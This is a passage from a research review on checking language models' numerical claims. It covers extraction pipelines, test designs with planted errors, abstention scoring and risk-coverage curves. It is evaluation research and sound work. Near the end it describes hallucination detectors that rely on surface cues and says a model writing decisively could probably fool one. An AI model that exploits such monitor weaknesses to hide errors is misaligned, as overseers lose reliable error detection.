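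Three papers triggered the check, and their final errors were 0.13, 0.2 and 3.4 orders of magnitude. (Yuan and Ramanathan don't explain why none of these matches the 0.06.) The largest error is a factor of about 2,500. For that paper, the check prevented the conversion error, but the model had also misread the curve.

The pipeline also rejects a curve that differs by more than a factor of 100 from values stated in the paper's text. In a run with the newer Claude Fable 5, this comparison rejected 26 candidate curves, and unit and convention checks sent 20 of the 329 papers to human review. Yuan and Ramanathan didn't measure how many of the rejected curves were right, but they did guard against one likely false alarm. A correct *g*² curve can look like a unit error, so the code doesn't correct units automatically when the declared quantity is in doubt.

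These checks prevented some huge errors, but they didn't make the pipeline accurate. Only 21% of its curves met the standard for a successful extraction, compared with 53% for an agent that used the same model but none of the pipeline's rules. The agent could choose how to read each graph, compare the result with the text and try again. The two systems differ in too many ways to show how much the agent's checking contributed.

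### Design ideas for language models

The ideas in this part are inferences from these fields, and none of the studies tested them on claims that a language model makes from its own knowledge.

A model should treat impossible claims differently from unlikely ones, and when it calls a claim impossible, it should state the assumption behind that judgment. "This mean can't be right if 28 people each gave one whole-number rating" is a better warning than "this mean is wrong", because a reader who knows there were three questions can dismiss it. A reader could dismiss the false alarm about the heat pump in the same way.

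Each warning should also record which rule fired and which numbers it compared. For the carpentry problem, the record would be "3,630 metres / 11 boards = 330 metres per board". Yuan and Ramanathan's system similarly labels proposals that need a closer look, for example because the plotted quantity is in doubt. With these records, developers could count each rule's false alarms and repair or drop the worst rules. They might also find faults that no single warning reveals. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) treat a run of failed checks across different patients as a sign that the measuring instrument is faulty. A run of failed unit checks could likewise point to a broken conversion tool.

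When numbers conflict, the model shouldn't automatically treat the last one as wrong. In the black plastic study, 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 can be corrected by changing the product to 420,000, the dose to 700, or the body weight to 6. Each repair changes one number, so Fellegi and Holt's principle doesn't favor any of them. Choosing between them requires the official reference dose and an approximate adult body weight.

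If a claim is unlikely but not impossible, the model should look it up or pass it to a person instead of replacing it with its own estimate. If it can do neither, it can report the number and say why it is surprising. Replacing unlikely claims would turn some true ones into false ones without the reader knowing. This matters most in medicine, where an extreme value may be a sign of an emergency.

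The threshold for a review should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. If a flagged claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, a review costs *r*, and an error that gets through costs *m*, then a review that reliably finds errors is worthwhile when

*p* > *r* / *m*.

In the 49 laboratories, about 5% of the cases with alerts involved a problem with the sample or test, so reviewing them all was worthwhile if missing a problem was worse than having to do about 19 reviews. A wrong drug dose from a language model might be as bad as having to run a thousand web searches, so the model should look up any dose with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A wrong number in a pub quiz might be only as bad as having to run two searches, so the model should search only if the number is more likely wrong than right.

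Selective editing suggests also weighing how much the conclusion depends on each number. The black plastic study contained many figures, but its comparison with the safety limit depended directly on the reference dose, calculated as 7,000 × 60. A model with time to check only one multiplication in that paper should have checked that one.

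## How to test whether checking reduces confident errors

A fair test runs the same model on the same questions with and without a check, and counts how many right answers change as well as how many wrong ones. It also needs claims with errors of known size, correct claims to measure false alarms, and prompts that don't mention checking. Published studies cover most of these requirements, but usually only one or two per study. The design below combines them but has not been tested.

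### Equal computing cost

A check makes a model write more text, which can raise accuracy by itself. The experiment should therefore compare three uses of the same model:

- It answers once.
- It answers and then runs the check.
- It spends the cost of the check on answering again from scratch, and gives the most common answer, or the median for a numerical estimate.

The check is worth its cost only if it beats answering again.

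In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (July 2026), Mirzaei made this comparison with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every mathematics question 16 times. Mirzaei used random subsets of these answers to plot accuracy against tokens, then compared each method with repeated answering at exactly the same number of tokens. No method reliably beat repeated answering in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. In all ten, the model criticised, rewrote or chose among its own answers.

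The cleanest comparison used the same eight answers to test two methods: taking the most common answer and letting the model pick the best one. With the smallest model, taking the most common answer was 8 to 11 points more accurate. With the largest, the difference was 1 to 2 points, which could be chance.

One of the methods lets the model decide whether to try again. The smallest model marked all of its answers correct, so it never tried again, and the method was equivalent to answering once. An experiment should therefore record how often a check marks an answer wrong.

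Some checks do better than voting with the same number of tokens. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits a solution into parts, proposes specific errors and tries to confirm each one. It rejected more wrong solutions than repeated voting did, with a cap on how many right ones it could reject. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers reported the best result at each token limit and varied more of the new method's settings. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model trained as a verifier matched or beat majority voting and needed as little as a third of the tokens.

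### Planted errors of known size

The planted errors should make numbers too high or too low by factors of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000. The table shows a correct claim about how many times an adult's heart beats in a day, and four false versions of it.

| Version | Beats per day | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100,000 | About 70 a minute |
| 3 times too high | 300,000 | About 210 a minute |
| 10 times too high | 1 million | About 12 a second |
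| 100 times too high | 10 million | About 120 a second |
| 1,000 times too high | 100 million | About 1,200 a second |

A check based on a rough estimate should catch large errors far more often than small ones. If a model catches threefold errors as often as thousandfold errors, it is probably recalling the exact value or using some other cue.

A number that is 1,000 times too high is also longer, and longer numbers can themselves cause errors. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting larger numbers into mathematics problems, with nothing else changed, made logical errors more common in every model except GPT-4o, with a rise of 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The test should therefore include correct claims with equally long numbers.

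Each false claim also needs a sound counterpart on the same subject, shown in a separate session so that the model can't compare the two. A strict score counts a pair only if the model flags the false claim and accepts the sound one. A model that flags everything or accepts everything then scores zero.

The prompt shouldn't suggest how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) includes a passage with four language errors. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o reported one. When the prompt suggested six, it reported six, but five were trivial or not errors. A grader that only counted reported errors would have recorded a large improvement.

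### The model's own errors

Even realistic planted errors can't replace a model's own errors in a test. Wu and colleagues trained small models on planted mistakes, and these models recognised a much smaller share of natural mistakes, which were made by copies trained only on correct solutions. A Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of the planted mistakes in Sudoku puzzles but 8% of the natural ones. For a Gemma 3 model doing multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%, even though the program that planted the mistakes could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones.

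An experimenter can collect natural errors by asking the model for quantities with known values and sorting the wrong answers by how far off they are. The experimenter can then test the check on planted and natural errors of the same size, which also removes one possible explanation for the gap that Self-Correction Bench found.

### Asked and unasked

Half the prompts should ask for a check, and half should set an ordinary task such as summarising a report. The premise critique benchmark showed that results can differ greatly between the two kinds of prompt. Asking for a check makes a difference even when the task already implies scrutiny. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of them with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with one that stressed verification. With the ordinary prompt,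 one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, found at most 3% of the contradictions between numbers.

### Measuring the outcome on 1,000 invented answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a check, a model answers 1,000 questions confidently and gets 700 right. The table shows what happens to those answers when the model adds a check. An answer counts as withheld if the model declines to answer or states a confidence below a threshold set in advance.

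| Answer without the check | Right with the check | Wrong with the check | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 650 | 10 | 40 | 700 |
| Wrong | 60 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 160 | 130 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe the result:

- **Confident error rate:** 160 / 1,000 = 16%, down from 30%.
- **Share withheld:** 130 / 1,000 = 13%.
- **Errors repaired:** 60 / 300 = 20%.
- **Right answers spoiled:** 10 / 700 = 1.4%. The check also withheld another 40 right answers.

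The check removed 150 of the original confident errors, correcting 60 and withholding 90, but it created 10 new ones. Right answers rose only from 700 to 710.

Measuring how often the check spoils right answers takes a large sample. With 150 questions per benchmark, Mirzaei could typically detect differences in accuracy of five or six percentage points. At the rates in the invented table, 150 questions would produce about 105 right answers, and the check would spoil one or two of them.

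### How withholding can look like improvement

Suppose the same model has no check but withholds the 300 answers it is least sure of, leaving 574 right and 126 wrong. Its confident error rate is 12.6%, compared with 16% for the checked model. Of the answers it gives, 18.0% are wrong, compared with 18.4% (160 / 870) for the checked model. The model without the check looks better on both measures, although it has corrected no answers and gives 136 fewer right ones.

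A risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of questions answered, shows the difference. To draw one, the experimenter withholds the least confident answers first and records the error rate among the rest at each step. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying trade-off between errors and rejected cases to work from 1970. The table gives points on two such curves, which are also invented.

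| Questions answered | Wrong answers, no check | Wrong answers, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 25% |
| 87% | 24% | 18% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% |

The 25% assumes that the checked model gives its original answers to the 130 questions where it had withheld them. The checked model makes fewer errors at every share of questions answered, so the check does more than make it answer less often. If the two curves coincided, the check would only have changed how often the model answers.

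*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots error rate against the share of questions answered, and summarises the curve by the area under it and the error rates when 80% and 90% of questions are answered. A model trained to decline may produce only one point instead of a curve. In that case, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends adjusting the threshold of the model it is compared with until both answer the same share.

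The comparison also depends on which confidence signal the unchecked model uses to decide which answers to withhold. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B answered 80% of a set of science questions. Its error rate was 27.1% when it used its own judgment of its answers as the signal, and 36.9% when it used the average probability of its tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate was 39.5% with the model's own judgment and 37.5% with a signal based on the total probability of each answer. The unchecked model should therefore use the best signal available without the check.

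The cost of an error can change which system is better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores *C* right and *E* wrong answers to *N* questions as

*U* = ((1 − *τ*)*C* − *τE*) / *N*.

This is the scoring from Kalai and colleagues' quiz on a different scale, with *τ* as the threshold. At *τ* = 0.75, the invented checked model scores 0.058 and the cautious one 0.049. At *τ* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one earns, and the scores fall to −0.073 and −0.056. The cautious model now scores higher, but a model that answers nothing would beat both with a score of zero, so both should withhold more answers.

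### A real check that withholds most answers

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (November 2026) tested a check that rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, has language models judge each one, and gives the answer only if the steps pass. The table shows the results for 300 attempts at graduate-level science questions with small open-weight models.

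| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, unchecked | 169 | 131 | 0 |
| After the check | 92 | 13 | 195 |

The check raised accuracy among the answers given from 56.3% to 87.6%, but the model answered only 35% of the questions and gave almost half as many right answers. A vote among eight answers used about as many output tokens and was 82.9% accurate at the same answer rate. The 4.8-point difference could easily be chance (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5). The check also reads much more text than it writes, so counting only output tokens understates its total token use. A vote among 30 answers used 1.57 times the check's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and was 92.7% accurate.

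In 90 attempts at competition mathematics, the system certified 19 answers, declined 2 and failed to finish 69. Experimenters should record why each answer is missing, because an unfinished attempt doesn't show whether the model detected an error.

### Right every time

A check that catches an error on one attempt may miss it on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) offers a way to measure this inconsistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all the variants in a group correctly across repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%.

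The scores don't measure how often models fail everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it. The exam is also a weak test of numerical checks, since visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers and only 12 of the questions are basic arithmetic.

The same scoring would suit a sanity check. A check that catches an error 90% of the time will catch it in all of four independent attempts only 66% of the time. If it wrongly flags a sound claim 5% of the time, it will flag that claim at least once in four independent attempts 19% of the time.

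A model's answer can also change with the wording. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models questions about who stands in front of whom, each in two equivalent versions. GPT-5-mini got 70% right in one version and 72% in the other, but it got both versions of a question right only 55% of the time. An experimenter could state each quantity in two units and count an error as caught only if the model flags it in both.

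### Wrong keys, memorised answers and unreliable graders

If the answer key is wrong, a real error that the check catches can be counted as a false alarm. A key that is wrong for 2% of the 1,000 invented questions would have 20 wrong answers, twice the number the check spoiled. The audit of REALFP's key flagged more than 2% of its questions. Each quantity should therefore have two independent sources, and whoever reviews a disputed answer shouldn't know whether it came from the checked model.

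A model that has seen the true value in training can also reject a false one by recall, which shows nothing about its ability to estimate. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google keeps 432 of the 544 private. Tests of estimation can also use quantities that nobody is likely to have published, as OpenEstimate did with random subgroups of a health survey.

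Language models can be unreliable graders. Gupta and colleagues asked outside models to judge the reasoning behind the 105 answers that had passed their check. These graders accepted the reasoning for 61% to 68% of the answers, although 88% of the answers matched the answer key. Either some right answers had faulty reasoning or the graders were wrong, and human experts would be needed to tell which. Pairs of open-weight graders agreed barely more often than chance would predict, partly because they accepted nearly everything.

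A program can grade numbers more reliably, but it also needs testing. Mirzaei wrote each of 1,819 correct answers in six formats, and the grading program accepted them all. That rules out the kind of formatting failure that distorted Atta-Duncan's first results. A full test should also include wrong answers, to see whether the program rejects them.

### Detectors that read surface cues

A detector can also score well without examining what it is supposed to judge. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (May 2026), using detectors meant to recognise bad reasoning. They collected ten responses per question from five models on four benchmarks, then ran two tests that changed only the endings. FORCE replaced every final answer with the right one, and REMOVE deleted the steps that stated an answer. The reasoning stayed the same, so a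 detector that judges reasoning should do about equally well in both tests.

Several did not. The table gives the ranking score, where 50% is chance, for three detectors on responses from Gemma-3-27B.

| Detector | Object tracking, FORCE | Object tracking, REMOVE | Graduate-level science, FORCE | Graduate-level science, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement among answers | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
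| RACE | 76% | 55% | 24% | 59% |
| TRACT | 77% | 77% | 74% | 74% |

RACE compares reasoning paths as well as answers, yet changing the endings moved its score by 21 points on one benchmark and 35 on the other. Its score of 24% means it usually rated bad reasoning as more reliable than good reasoning. The 50% scores for exact agreement are less informative because FORCE makes all the answers identical, so that detector has nothing to compare.

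TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, ignores the final answer by design, so its stability is expected. It relies on features such as question marks, hedging words and the length of each step. These are also surface cues, and a model that learned to write decisively could probably fool it. Its score ranged from 45% to 84% across models and benchmarks. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept that passing both tests doesn't prove a detector checks the logic.

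A model may also detect planted numerical errors from surface cues, such as an unusual string of zeros. One remedy is to pair each true claim with a false one that keeps the digits and changes only the unit, for example by giving the world's cement output in kilograms instead of tonnes. Tonnes should be the correct unit in half the pairs and kilograms in the other half, as with a cow that weighs 600 kilograms. A model that has only learned to distrust one of the units will then fail half the pairs.
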